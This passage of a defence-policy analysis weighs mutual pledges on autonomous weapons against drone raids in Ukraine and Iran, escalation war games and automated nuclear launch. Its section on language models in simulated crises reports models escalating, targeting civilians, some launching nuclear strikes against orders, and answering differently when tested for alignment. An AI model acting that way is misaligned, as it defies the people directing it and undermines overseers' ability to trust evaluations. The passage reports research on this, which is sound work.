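No autonomous incidents agreement exists yet. The closest thing is the channel for AI-related incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026, along with faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Before the summit, Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reported that the proposal could include a warning when an autonomous system did something the other side might mistake for an attack, which is close to what Horowitz and Scharre had in mind. But the two governments still have to agree on how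 serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected the channel to deal with rogue software agents and cyberattacks, so it might not reach the officers who command drones.

### Keeping swarms away from borders and nuclear forces

Governments could also keep autonomous weapons out of certain places. CNAS suggests demilitarized zones, airline routes and areas that several states claim. This would prevent unplanned encounters in which each side's software might trigger the other's. But a government that withdraws its drones from a disputed island may seem to be giving up its claim, so the rule would be hardest to agree on where it would help most. Horowitz and Scharre think the rule would work best where rivals already accept that a region is in dispute and have measures to keep their forces apart.

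A similar limit around nuclear forces would instead protect second-strike capability. It would also lower the chance that an autonomous weapon would hit part of a nuclear command system by mistake. Horowitz and colleagues find this particularly worrying because some command systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Submarines are harder to protect this way, because a protected zone in the open ocean would show where they patrol. Chinese and British missile submarines have to pass through narrow waters to reach their main targets, so a ban on posting drones in a few straits could protect them without revealing their patrol areas. However, the ban would restrict the navies that most want to watch those straits.

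Limits of this kind remain proposals, and Altmann and Sauer preferred a ban on use.

### Would such rules matter in a war?

Critics object that voluntary rules leave the arms race untouched. War on the Rocks says the American and Chinese arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement, and would not restrain innovation or change the balance of power. Bessent presented this as a virtue, saying human involvement had "nothing to do with competition".

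In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre replied that fears of an AI arms race were overblown, because military spending on AI was modest and armed forces were adopting it much as they had adopted computers. That reply is harder to defend now that both governments treat AI as central to their rivalry. A better reply is that nobody has a workable way to stop the race. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, calls a blanket ban on AI technologies unfeasible and unrealistic, and even Altmann and Sauer would not restrict the technology itself.

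An arms race also need not lead to war while both sides can still retaliate, but it may take away that ability. In the earlier missile example, better guidance raised the force each side needed for deterrence from 80 missiles to 400. Rules on where drones may fly and when they may shoot can make a crisis safer, but they would not prevent a change like that or ensure that the next generation of weapons leaves both sides secure.

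The other main objection is that armed forces will drop the rules once fighting starts. Horowitz and Scharre themselves give an example. Before the First World War, the law required warships to follow certain procedures when attacking merchant ships. Submarines could obey only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, so navies turned to unrestricted submarine warfare.

One reply is that these rules are meant for the period before a war, when a mistake can still start one. Horowitz says that an incidents agreement would work best in peacetime. Some rules also hold during fighting. When Indian and Chinese troops clashed in the Himalayas in 2020, both sides generally avoided firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005. CNAS thinks this restraint probably reduced deaths, although the agreements did not prevent the clashes.

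A rule is more likely to last if breaking it hurts the side that breaks it. An army that kills prisoners, for example, gives enemy soldiers a reason not to surrender. Shugart applies similar logic to drones, and would have the United States and its allies adopt such rules even if China refused, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Announcing the rules would help states that want to avoid a conflict, but it would not restrain a state that wants one. A declaration alone also does not make a norm, as Shugart's 2024 report for CNAS accepts.

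How long a shoot-second rule would last depends on how many weapons each side would lose by waiting. A commander who would lose 5 of 100 drones to the enemy's first volley can keep the rule during a crisis. If the volley would destroy 80, commanders on both sides will want to abandon the rule as soon as they expect a fight.

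## Do autonomous weapons reward whoever strikes first?

If autonomous weapons let an attacker cripple its rival in the first volley, giving them up makes it safer to wait, as supporters of mutual pledges argue. If they don't, a pledge does little to reduce the danger of a pre-emptive strike. No two large autonomous forces are known to have fought each other, so the evidence comes from wars in which people still piloted most of the drones. Two raids in June 2025 suggest that cheap drones favour whoever moves first, but the same sort of drone has made it very hard to advance on the front line in Ukraine, which suggests the opposite.

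### Ukraine's raid on the Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used 117 small drones to attack bombers and radar aircraft at four Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The drones flew out of wooden cabins on trucks parked near the bases, whose roofs opened by remote control. Ukraine's security service had spent about 18 months preparing the operation, which it called Spider's Web, and had reportedly recruited Russian truck drivers who did not know what they were carrying. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* puts the price of each drone at $600 to $1,000, so the 117 drones cost at most about $117,000. The bombers were parked in the open, protected by little more than car tyres laid on top of them.

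These drones were not autonomous by the usual definition. People chose the targets in advance, and pilots in Ukraine flew the drones over Russia's mobile-phone networks. Open-source autopilot software kept the drones steady when the signal lagged. CSIS thinks image recognition probably helped the pilots hit weak points such as fuel tanks, but CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, found no direct evidence of this.

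Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials thought the drones had hit at most 20 and destroyed about 10, according to Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025) concluded that the raid had put 12 to 14 bombers out of action, at least for a while, and that Russia had lost about a fifth of the bombers it had ready for combat. (An estimate of up to 70 per cent, which CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* cites, goes with Ukraine's own count of aircraft and looks far too high.)

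Russia no longer builds these types of bomber, so it cannot easily replace the ones it lost. But the raid did not reduce the bombing of Ukraine. Russia moved many of its bombers to the Far East, about 8,000 kilometres from the war, and a typical mission now takes 23 hours instead of four or five. Crews still flew more missions than before, and the number of missiles and drones Russia launched at Ukraine rose from about 90 a day in January 2025 to 140 a day in August. The longer flights may limit Russia later, since each Tu-95 should reportedly fly no more than 200 hours a year, which eight or nine such missions use up. CEPA notes that the raid came just before a round of peace talks and did not change Russia's position in them.

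The raid did a lot of damage for what it cost Ukraine. But removing a fifth of an enemy's bombers, only for the enemy to bomb harder afterward, would be a poor reason to start a war. Ukraine had already been fighting for more than three years, so we can learn little from its decision to launch the raid about whether drones would tempt a country at peace to strike first.

A pledge covering only autonomous weapons would have permitted the raid, but it would have kept the next one difficult. According to Lawfare, fixed-wing drones are hard for people to fly but use almost ten times less energy than hovering drones, so software that could fly them without a pilot would let an attacker carry much more or launch from much farther away. The raid's pilots also needed Russian phone masts to control the drones. Russia could guard against a repeat by cutting mobile service around its bases, but that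 would not stop drones that could find the bombers by themselves.

### Israel's opening strike on Iran

Less than two weeks later, early on 13 June, Israel attacked Iran. Israeli intelligence officials told ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, that about 70 commandos whom Israel had recruited from Iran and its neighbours fired drones and missiles from inside the country at air-defence batteries and ballistic-missile launchers. Gunn (2025), in *How Iran's air defense systems were defeated so quickly*, describes operators controlling the weapons from outside Iran, perhaps over Iran's own phone network. The accounts differ on where the operators were, but in both, people did the aiming. ProPublica also reports that most of the teams worked from a target list that the Israeli air force gave them.

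More than 200 Israeli aircraft followed the drones within minutes and struck over 100 targets. Israel lost no crewed aircraft in the 12 days of war, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026). The drones only partly explain this, because Israeli jets had already destroyed much of Iran's air defence in 2024.

The effect on Iran's retaliation is the best evidence that drones can reward a first strike. One commando team hit a missile launcher, and Israeli analysts believe that Iran then delayed its reply because it feared attacks on other launchers from inside the country. Gunn reports that the first response consisted of about 100 drones and no ballistic missiles. Israel says it prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran fired 150 in its first two waves, but later waves had only tens. Estimates of the share of Iran's launchers that Israel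 destroyed range from a third, according to CSIS, to the 80 per cent claimed by officials cited by ProPublica.

Israel's gain lasted about eight months. Iran had roughly 1,300 missiles left in June 2025 and 2,500 by February 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). The Alma Center (2026), an Israeli research group, estimated only 1,000 to 1,200 missiles in early 2026, with about 100 serviceable launchers. The higher figure seems more likely, since The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months* (2026) also gives about 2,500 for the eve of the next war. That war began on 28 February, when the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran. The two countries carried out around 30,000 attacks in about 40 days. By August, Israeli defence officials were again shocked at how quickly Iran was rebuilding.

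A gain that wears off so quickly gives the attacker a reason to strike again. Israel bombed Iranian missile plants in October 2024, expecting to set production back by a year or more. Iran recovered within months, and the Israeli military moved an attack tentatively planned for autumn 2025 forward to June. Israel would have had this motive for preventive war even without drones, and a pledge on autonomous weapons would not have taken away its jets or commandos.

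### The front line in Ukraine

Drones are the main obstacle to movement along the front in Ukraine. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news site, finds that cheap drones have made mechanized assaults nearly impossible. Both armies have withdrawn most of their forces to 20 to 50 kilometres behind the line, and soldiers advance in twos and threes while commanders watch them on video. DW's *Ukraine's kill zone, where drones hunt humans* (2026) describes a belt up to 30 kilometres deep where anything that moves is likely to attract a drone.

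Offensives in Ukraine have mostly stalled, but both sides have still taken ground with the help of drones. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine, Russia set stage for climax of Battle of Donbas* (2026) reported in October that Russia's net gains had largely flatlined during the year, despite heavy casualties. But Russian troops had overrun much of the city of Kostiantynivka in May and June by slipping through in large numbers under cover of drones, artillery and glide bombs. Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, largely because it had expanded its drone operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2026). In June, Re: Russia (2026) thought that Ukrainian drones could cause parts of the Russian front to collapse within three to six months if Russia failed to adapt, but in October Russian troops were still advancing slowly in Donetsk.

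People pilot most of these drones. Some Ukrainian models have automated terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks a target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, even if jamming has cut the pilot's link to it. Most pledges would permit this because a human chooses the target. Both armies want to go further, and Euromaidan Press' *What Ukraine's fifth year of war will really look like* describes them as rushing to develop weapons that jamming cannot affect. So although the front is a good test of cheap drones, it is a poor test of autonomous weapons.

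Drones make surprise raids more effective but offensives harder, because a raider only has to destroy something, whereas an invader has to move people and vehicles across open ground and keep them there in view of drones. That suggests drones increase the temptation to strike first for a government that wants to wreck a missile force or a nuclear programme, and reduce it for one that wants territory. But the drone defences along the front in Ukraine took years to build up. An army that crossed a border without warning might meet few drones in the first days, when surprise matters most.

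### What a surprise attack cannot destroy

Both raids hit targets that were expensive, few in number and easy to find, whereas drones are cheap, numerous and hard to find. Iran still had thousands of attack drones in early April 2026, after more than a month of bombing, and an American official told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that workers can build more in small warehouses. Analysts cited by the Post say these drones matter more than missiles for controlling the Strait of Hormuz, because one hit on a ship is enough to frighten off insurers. Iranian airstrikes damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at American military sites.

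So a cheap drone force can work as a conventional second-strike capability. The earlier example of two rivals with swarms assigned a value of only 0.1 to being struck first, on the assumption that it would be ruinous. That might be about right if each side kept its drones in a few depots, or in containers on a few ships. If each scattered them among hundreds of sheds, the value would be much higher and there would be less reason to strike first. Where a state stores its swarm may therefore affect stability more than whether it owns one.

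Analysts who think drones reward striking first usually have air bases in mind. CSIS's *Relative Superiority in the Drone Age* argues that small drones shrink an attacker's window of advantage from hours to seconds, and that survival now depends on detecting a raid before it launches or launching one's own. The second option encourages pre-emptive war, but the case for it is convincing only while aircraft are parked in the open. CSIS's account of Spider's Web also recommends jamming, closer surveillance of the area around military sites, and fortified hangars, which cost far less than a war.

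Defences against long-range drones have had mixed results so far. In 2025, Ukrainian military sources told CEPA that large, slow, long-range drones were getting through Russian air defences less and less often, which is partly why Ukraine resorted to trucks. CEPA (2026) found that the Gulf states and the United States had relied on crewed aircraft to shoot down Iranian long-range drones. Drones still got through repeatedly and hit targets including the American embassy in Riyadh and Amazon data centres. Russia carried out 5,744 strikes with long-range drones in June 2026, about 190 a day, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), a German political foundation. Defences have not made such attacks pointless, but the attacks have not disarmed Ukraine or made it surrender.

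Autonomy would help both attackers and defenders. It would make jamming much less useful, which favours the attacker. It would also let a defender launch swarms of cheap interceptors without a pilot for each one, which might have closed the gap in the Gulf. A pledge that banned both uses would keep jamming effective but deny defenders those interceptors. Negotiators could exempt weapons that attack only incoming drones and missiles, though a drone that can ram another drone in flight could probably ram a parked aircraft too.

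### Could drones find mobile missiles and submarines?

The stakes are higher for nuclear forces, but a handful of surviving weapons may be enough to deter an attack. Mobile launchers used to seem safe. American pilots had great trouble finding Iraq's in 1991, and CEPA describes Israel's campaign of June 2025 as arguably the first air campaign to destroy them on a large scale. Drones circled over Iran almost unopposed in the wars of 2025 and 2026. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that armed drones found and struck many launchers in 2025, some of them shortly before they were due to fire. In 2026, drones probably also watched the exits of the underground bunkers where Iran had hidden its missiles.

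An armed drone overhead makes a mobile launcher easier to hit. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can move 20 kilometres during a missile's half-hour flight. If the drone can strike within a minute, the launcher will have moved less than 700 metres.

Counting the surviving launchers has proved very hard, though. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports the Israeli military's claim that it had disabled 70 per cent of Iran's launchers by day 16. In early April, according to Ynetnews' *Iran still has half its missile launchers despite weeks of strikes*, Israeli officials thought about 25 per cent still worked, not counting buried ones, while American intelligence thought about half were intact. In May, after Iran had reopened almost all its underground stores, an American official put the surviving share of mobile launchers at 75 per cent. Part of the confusion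 came from Iran's many decoys, and another Ynetnews report says American officials did not know how many of the launchers they had destroyed were real.

Even the best of these results would not disarm a nuclear power. Suppose that a state has 40 mobile launchers, and that an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each of them:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
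|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0.01% |
| 95% | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |

The top row of the table shows the 80 per cent that Israeli officials claimed for June 2025, against a country without working air defences. The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that the attacker catches or misses each launcher independently. Israel had penetrated Iran's communications so thoroughly that it lured senior commanders to a bunker with a fake message and then bombed it. An attacker who could read every launcher's orders might catch all 40, doing far better than the table implies, but might catch none if the victim changed its codes the night before.

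Specialists worry most about China. *Is the Hunt Back On?* uses Wu Riqiang's model to simulate an American nuclear strike on Chinese forces. In the simulation, a strike today would destroy all of China's missile silos, and one in 2035 would leave at most two or three silo-based missiles. China's mobile missiles would fare badly in their garrisons. If China had dispersed them on high alert, a strike in the 2030s could leave at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads. Those warheads could still devastate American cities, although advocates of missile defence hope to stop an attack of about that size.

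CSIS nevertheless concludes that such a strike would remain very difficult. The United States would have to keep half its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, and it could not count on controlling Chinese airspace well enough for drones to loiter there. Autonomy might help a little with the airspace problem, since a drone that needs no radio link can keep searching for targets under heavy jamming, but it would still have to survive Chinese air defences.

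Much of the disagreement about submarines depends on whose submarines are meant. China usually has one of its six missile submarines on patrol, and CSIS describes them as "two magnitudes noisier" than American and Russian ones. If that means a hundred times as much sound energy, and sound weakens with the square of the distance, a drone can hear the Chinese boat ten times farther away and so cover a hundred times the area. If a drone can hear a quiet submarine 2 kilometres away and a noisy one 20 kilometres away, covering a patrol zone of 5 million square kilometres takes about 400,000 drones for the quiet submarine and 4,000 for the noisy one. These distances are invented, and sound in a real ocean bends and gets lost in other noise. Michael Horowitz's doubts about drones that search the ocean are therefore persuasive for the quietest submarines. Altmann and Sauer's fear of a drone that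 follows a submarine is more realistic for a noisy one, especially if the drone picks it up as it leaves port and never has to search.

A pledge on autonomous weapons would do little about this. Militaries find launchers and submarines mainly with satellites, underwater microphones, unarmed drones and AI that interprets their data, none of which are weapons. An ordinary missile or a remotely piloted drone can then destroy the target.

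### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a comparison of remotely piloted and autonomous drones attacking the same defended targets under the same jamming. If the autonomous ones did only slightly better, a pledge that left the piloted ones in service would barely reduce the danger of surprise attack. This evidence will probably come from Ukraine before it comes from any laboratory, since both armies there want drones that jamming cannot stop. It would also help to know how much of a dispersed swarm survives an enemy's first volley, which armed forces could estimate in exercises.

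A government could test whether an attacker could track its nuclear forces. It could send a missile brigade into the countryside for a month, or a submarine out to sea, and order its own analysts to follow it with every sensor they have. Losing it for a few hours each week would be reassuring, because an attacker has to know where every target is at the same moment. Some governments have probably run such tests already, but they have good reason to keep the results secret, so their rivals will keep guessing and cautious planners will assume the worst.

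## Do autonomous weapons speed up escalation or slow it down?

Most clashes between rival states stop short of war. One side loses an aircraft or a patrol boat, its government protests or hits back, and the dispute ends there or escalates. Autonomous weapons could make escalation either less or more likely. A government that loses a machine has no dead crew to avenge, so it may let the matter drop. But two groups of machines could turn one stray shot into a battle before any officer understood what had happened. Recent wars provide little evidence about either effect. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and from war games, in which people play through an invented crisis while researchers record what they decide.

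### Losing a machine instead of a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The drone's lack of a crew might explain the difference, but so might other things that changed in between. To isolate the effect, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran the same crisis several times in *Wargame of Drones*, changing only whether the aircraft had a crew.

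The players were 28 people with military experience, in seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to advise a commander. In the scenario, a fictional state called Katunia fires a missile at an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying over a neighbouring ally, and the wreckage falls on Katunian soil. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

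None of the teams that lost the drone recommended strikes, while all of the teams that lost the crew did. The drone teams proposed responses such as a complaint to the United Nations, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the border. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. The crew teams worried about looking weak, and two of the three planned to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. But even they tried to limit the damage. One chose to hit hangars, where few people would die, and another chose to hit a single missile site.

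Seven is a small number of teams, but the split is hard to attribute to chance. If exactly three teams would have chosen strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that they would be the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35. The size of the effect is much less certain. Even if 30 per cent of all such teams would strike after losing a drone, there would be about a 1 in 4 chance that all four teams that lost one would hold back.

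Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar story to 158 American officers, who chose one of five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. So pilot deaths were not the only reason for the difference.

Human pilots on the ground flew the drones in these studies, but the results should also apply to the loss of an autonomous drone, since it has nobody on board either. They do not show what happens when a drone kills people. If an autonomous drone sinks a patrol boat, the boat's government is in the same position as the three teams that chose strikes.

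The players also knew that the Predator was old and cheap. It cost just over $4 million, compared with $17 million for the MC-12. But price may matter less than it seems. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to wear off after repeated losses, and to wear off sooner in states with few drones.

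### More incidents, each less dangerous

Restraint after each drone loss will not make a region safer if losses become much more common. Lin-Greenberg points out that a rival who expects no retaliation may shoot down drones more readily, as players did in another of his games. In a later talk, described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he added that leaders may be more willing to start confrontations when they risk no lives. He expects conflicts to be more frequent but generally less intense.

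The number of retaliatory strikes to expect in a year is the number of encounters, times the chance of a shootdown in each, times the chance that a shootdown leads to strikes. With invented figures:

| | Encounters a year | Chance of a shootdown | Chance that a shootdown leads to strikes | Strikes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 20 | 1% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Remotely piloted drones | 100 | 5% | 1% | 0.05 |
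| Autonomous drones that return fire | 100 | 5% | 5% | 0.25 |

Switching from crewed aircraft to remotely piloted drones multiplies the shootdowns by 25, from one every five years to five a year. It halves the number of strikes, because the loss of a drone leads to strikes 1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a crewed aircraft. If the rate for drones were 2 per cent, the switch would not change the number of strikes, and at 3 per cent it would increase it. Four teams are too few to distinguish a rate of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent. Researchers would need about 150 teams, none of them choosing strikes, to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 2 per cent.

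The last row assumes that return fire kills someone in about 8 per cent of shootdowns, and that governments react to those deaths as they do to the loss of a crew. Together, these assumptions cancel the benefit of having no crew of one's own.

### Fights at machine speed

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the research institute RAND, describes a war game with AI and autonomous systems on the battlefield. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation, meaning that the conflict grew although nobody had chosen to widen it. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve. Such a signal works only if the other side notices it, and the other side can't see a software setting. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. For example, an officer might hold fire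 to show that he wants to stop fighting, and the enemy's software might treat him only as an easier target.

The game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. Lin-Greenberg's result has the same implication, because an attacker has little to fear from striking a drone that its owner will not fight over.

This was a single game, so it cannot show how the same crisis would have gone at human speed. Designers of such games also have to decide how the machines behave, and no one yet knows how real ones would. Lin-Greenberg's games avoid the second problem because they test only how people react to a loss.

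CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a worry about "flash wars" that move too fast for anyone to stop. The usual comparison is with the stock-market flash crash of 2010. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the market in minutes, and the market then recovered. The crash shows that programs can together do damage that none of their owners wanted, faster than people can step in, but it does not show how often this happens. Rival swarms would meet far less often than trading programs do, which leaves fewer chances for an accident but also fewer chances to learn from a small one. Military losses, such as a sunken ship, also could not be reversed as the market's were.

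How far a fight between autonomous weapons would spread depends on what they are allowed to attack as well as how fast they fire. Suppose that two groups of drones over the sea trade shots every two seconds, and that a report takes ten minutes to reach a minister and produce an order. The drones could trade 300 shots in that time, while two ships that fired every five minutes would trade only two. If the software may attack only other drones, a group of 100 can lose at most 100 drones, and the fight would end without deaths. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that the two governments might well not escalate further. The danger is much greater if the software may also attack ships, air bases or radar stations, because people would then die before the minister's order arrived.

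The targets a swarm is allowed to attack may matter as much as how fast it reacts. Altmann and Sauer's scenario of two swarms in a crisis is most worrying when the swarms are protecting something with people in it, as they usually would be.

### Who may launch

A government that fears losing contact with its nuclear forces can let junior officers, or software, launch them. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to study how such fears affect decisions. It had 580 players in 115 teams. Most players were American, but some sessions were held abroad, including in Thailand and Argentina. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state whose equally strong neighbour stirred up a revolt in a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

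The researchers gave some teams an "exploit", a way to hack the neighbour's nuclear command network and stop it from launching. They told other teams that the neighbour could do this to them. Some teams were in both situations, and a control group was in neither.

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario. In the harsher one 9 per cent did, and every one of them had the exploit:

| | Used nuclear weapons in the harsher scenario |
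|---|---|
| Exploit only | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 0% |
| Neither | 0% |

Teams that feared hacking mostly held back, and some players explained that they doubted their own weapons would work. This fits Ellsberg's threshold, even though it seems to contradict the theory that fear of being disarmed makes a government strike first, because a hacked network disrupts a first strike as well as a reply. In the earlier example, striking first was worth 0.6 and being struck 0.1, which gave a threshold of 0.44. If hacking lowers these values to 0.3 and 0, the threshold rises to 0.70 and the government waits. A swarm that could destroy missiles on the ground would also lower the value of being struck to 0, but a surprise attack would still be worth 0.6, so the threshold would fall to 0.40. The games therefore do not show that fear of swarms would be harmless.

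The exploit was dangerous because players trusted it too much. The briefing was equally vague about how long the exploit and the vulnerability would last, yet 82 per cent of the teams that had only the exploit used it in the harsher scenario. Over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans. Of the 43 teams that planned to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 relied on hacking, and about half of those combined it with other kinds of attack. A government that trusted its swarms as much could make the same mistake.

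The second danger Schneider and colleagues describe is a slower effect of the fear of hacking. Some vulnerable teams gave launch authority to local commanders or to software so that hacking could not stop them from retaliating. One team told its commanders to launch after a successful hack, even without a nuclear attack. These measures protect against being disarmed but make an accidental launch more likely.

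The games had no live opponent who could retaliate, and the exploit was deliberately made far more powerful than a real one is likely to be. The teams also knew that nobody would die, which may have made them bolder than a real cabinet would be.

Schwartz and Horowitz found another reason to automate, since doing so may frighten an opponent into giving way. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there, first vaguely and then with an explicit nuclear threat. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other software would launch as soon as Russia's warning systems detected a NATO attack.

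In a survey of 800 British citizens, respondents put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control. Automation also raised the share strongly opposed to defying the threat from 11 per cent to 20 per cent. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out the line saying that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

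The results were different again for 117 British members of parliament, who put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions but were some 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

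The target may back down more often when a threat is automated, but this doesn't show that automation prevents escalation. If the target doesn't back down, nobody can stop the launch. Citizens in the first survey also thought an accidental launch was 13 percentage points more likely with automation, though the MPs' estimates did not differ significantly. A government that gains from such threats also has a reason to make more of them.

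### What the 1983 alarm would have done to a machine

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov heard a siren and saw the word "Launch" on a screen, but correctly judged that the alarm was false (World Economic Forum, 2018). Under the rule in Schwartz and Horowitz's automated scenario, a false alarm of that kind would have been enough to fire a nuclear missile.

A false warning of attack would not have been enough to trigger Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, because it checked for radiation, tremors and changes in air pressure from a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. The risk from automation therefore depends heavily on what triggers it, and a machine that responds only to an actual explosion is much safer than one that responds to a warning.

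The alarm shows that a machine can be badly wrong about an attack and that a doubting human can catch the error. But the machine was a warning system, not a weapon, and the incident does not show that Petrov alone prevented a war. His superiors might have doubted the alarm too, and Schwartz and Horowitz say only that a report from him could have led to immediate retaliation.

People in the system were not always a safeguard, either. Soviet intelligence used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. The biased estimates contributed to a scare in which Soviet forces raised their readiness during Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise.

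### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also had language models play national leaders. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) gave five models, including GPT-4, control of imaginary countries that could do anything from negotiating trade deals to using nuclear weapons, while another model worked out the consequences. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all five tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly, though peaceful actions were more common and nuclear strikes were rare. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Some disobeyed orders by launching nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

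Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three chose civilian targets, LLaMA about 3.5 times per crisis and Gemini 0.9 times. The average civilian harm the models accepted rose by about two-thirds between the early and late turns.

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), newer models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. League and Dawson expected the same in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), when they set two nuclear-armed AI players against each other over a border. But the players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side got extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the models write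 their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so they cannot say which change from Payne's design mattered.

Only 9 per cent of the human teams in Schneider and colleagues' harsher scenario used nuclear weapons, but the models faced different scenarios and rules, so the results do not show that models are ten times as warlike. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) made a closer comparison. It gave 107 national security experts and simulated players the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found differences in their behaviour. Running a model a thousand times will not remove a bias that is present in every run. Models can also repeat history instead of reasoning. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*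 (2026) indicates that testing can also change a model's answers.

Even a perfect study of this kind would teach us little about autonomous weapons. The models in these games run a country and choose among diplomacy, invasion and nuclear war. The software in a drone, which may not include a language model, decides whether a shape on a camera is a tank. Its typical mistake is to hit the wrong object, which these games cannot measure.

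The studies are better evidence about software that advises commanders, which Drinkall set out to test, than about autonomous weapons. They would become more relevant to weapons if armed forces used language models to interpret orders given to a swarm. For now, a pledge on autonomous weapons would not cover the advisory software, because a human still gives the order.

### What a pledge would take away

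A mutual ban on autonomous weapons that still allowed remotely piloted drones would remove the speed of autonomous systems without putting crews back on board. In the table of encounters above, it would move both sides from the bottom row to the middle one and cut the expected strikes from 0.25 a year to 0.05. This is the strongest argument for a pledge from the war games, because the restraint in Lin-Greenberg's results does not depend on autonomy.

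The gain would be smaller if jamming made remote control unreliable and the two sides sent crewed aircraft instead. With the same figures, they would then expect 0.10 strikes a year, which is still better than 0.25. The gain would disappear if either side could switch its drones to autonomous mode during a crisis.

A ban would make accidents rarer but would not end them. Remote pilots can misidentify a ship, much as Patriot crews misjudged friendly aircraft in 2003. Simple precautions may prevent as many accidents as a ban. Breaking Defense reports that Shugart's case for one-sided safety rules drew on a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, and that the game's expert players reached the same conclusion. This is the players' judgement, not a measured effect, but it makes sense, because a drone that holds its fire prevents an accident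 whatever the other side has signed.

A pledge on conventional autonomous weapons would neither prevent a nuclear false alarm nor slow the response to one. It would not cover warning satellites, because they are not weapons, and it would cover missiles that launch automatically only if its drafters named them. The drafters would have good reason to include these missiles, but a government that thought automation made its threats more frightening would have a reason to refuse.

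## What happened after earlier pledges on discrete weapons

Whether a pledge calms a rival depends on whether the rival believes it, copies it and keeps its own side of it. Governments have made many such promises about *discrete weapons*, meaning weapons that a treaty can identify, count and ban as objects. These six differ widely in what they covered and in how anyone could check them:

| Pledge | Who was bound | What it limited | How rivals could check | What happened |
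|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | All parties, unequally | Building large warships | Spies and newspapers | Held until the mid-1930s |
| Nuclear test halt, 1958–61 | Both superpowers, without a treaty | Test explosions | Easily in the air, poorly underground | Soviet Union ended it without warning |
| Biological weapons, 1969 and 1972 | United States, then all parties | Development and possession | No required inspections | Soviet Union secretly broke it |
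| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991–92 | United States, then the Soviet Union and Russia | Mainly deployment | No agreed method | Large cuts, never put into a treaty |
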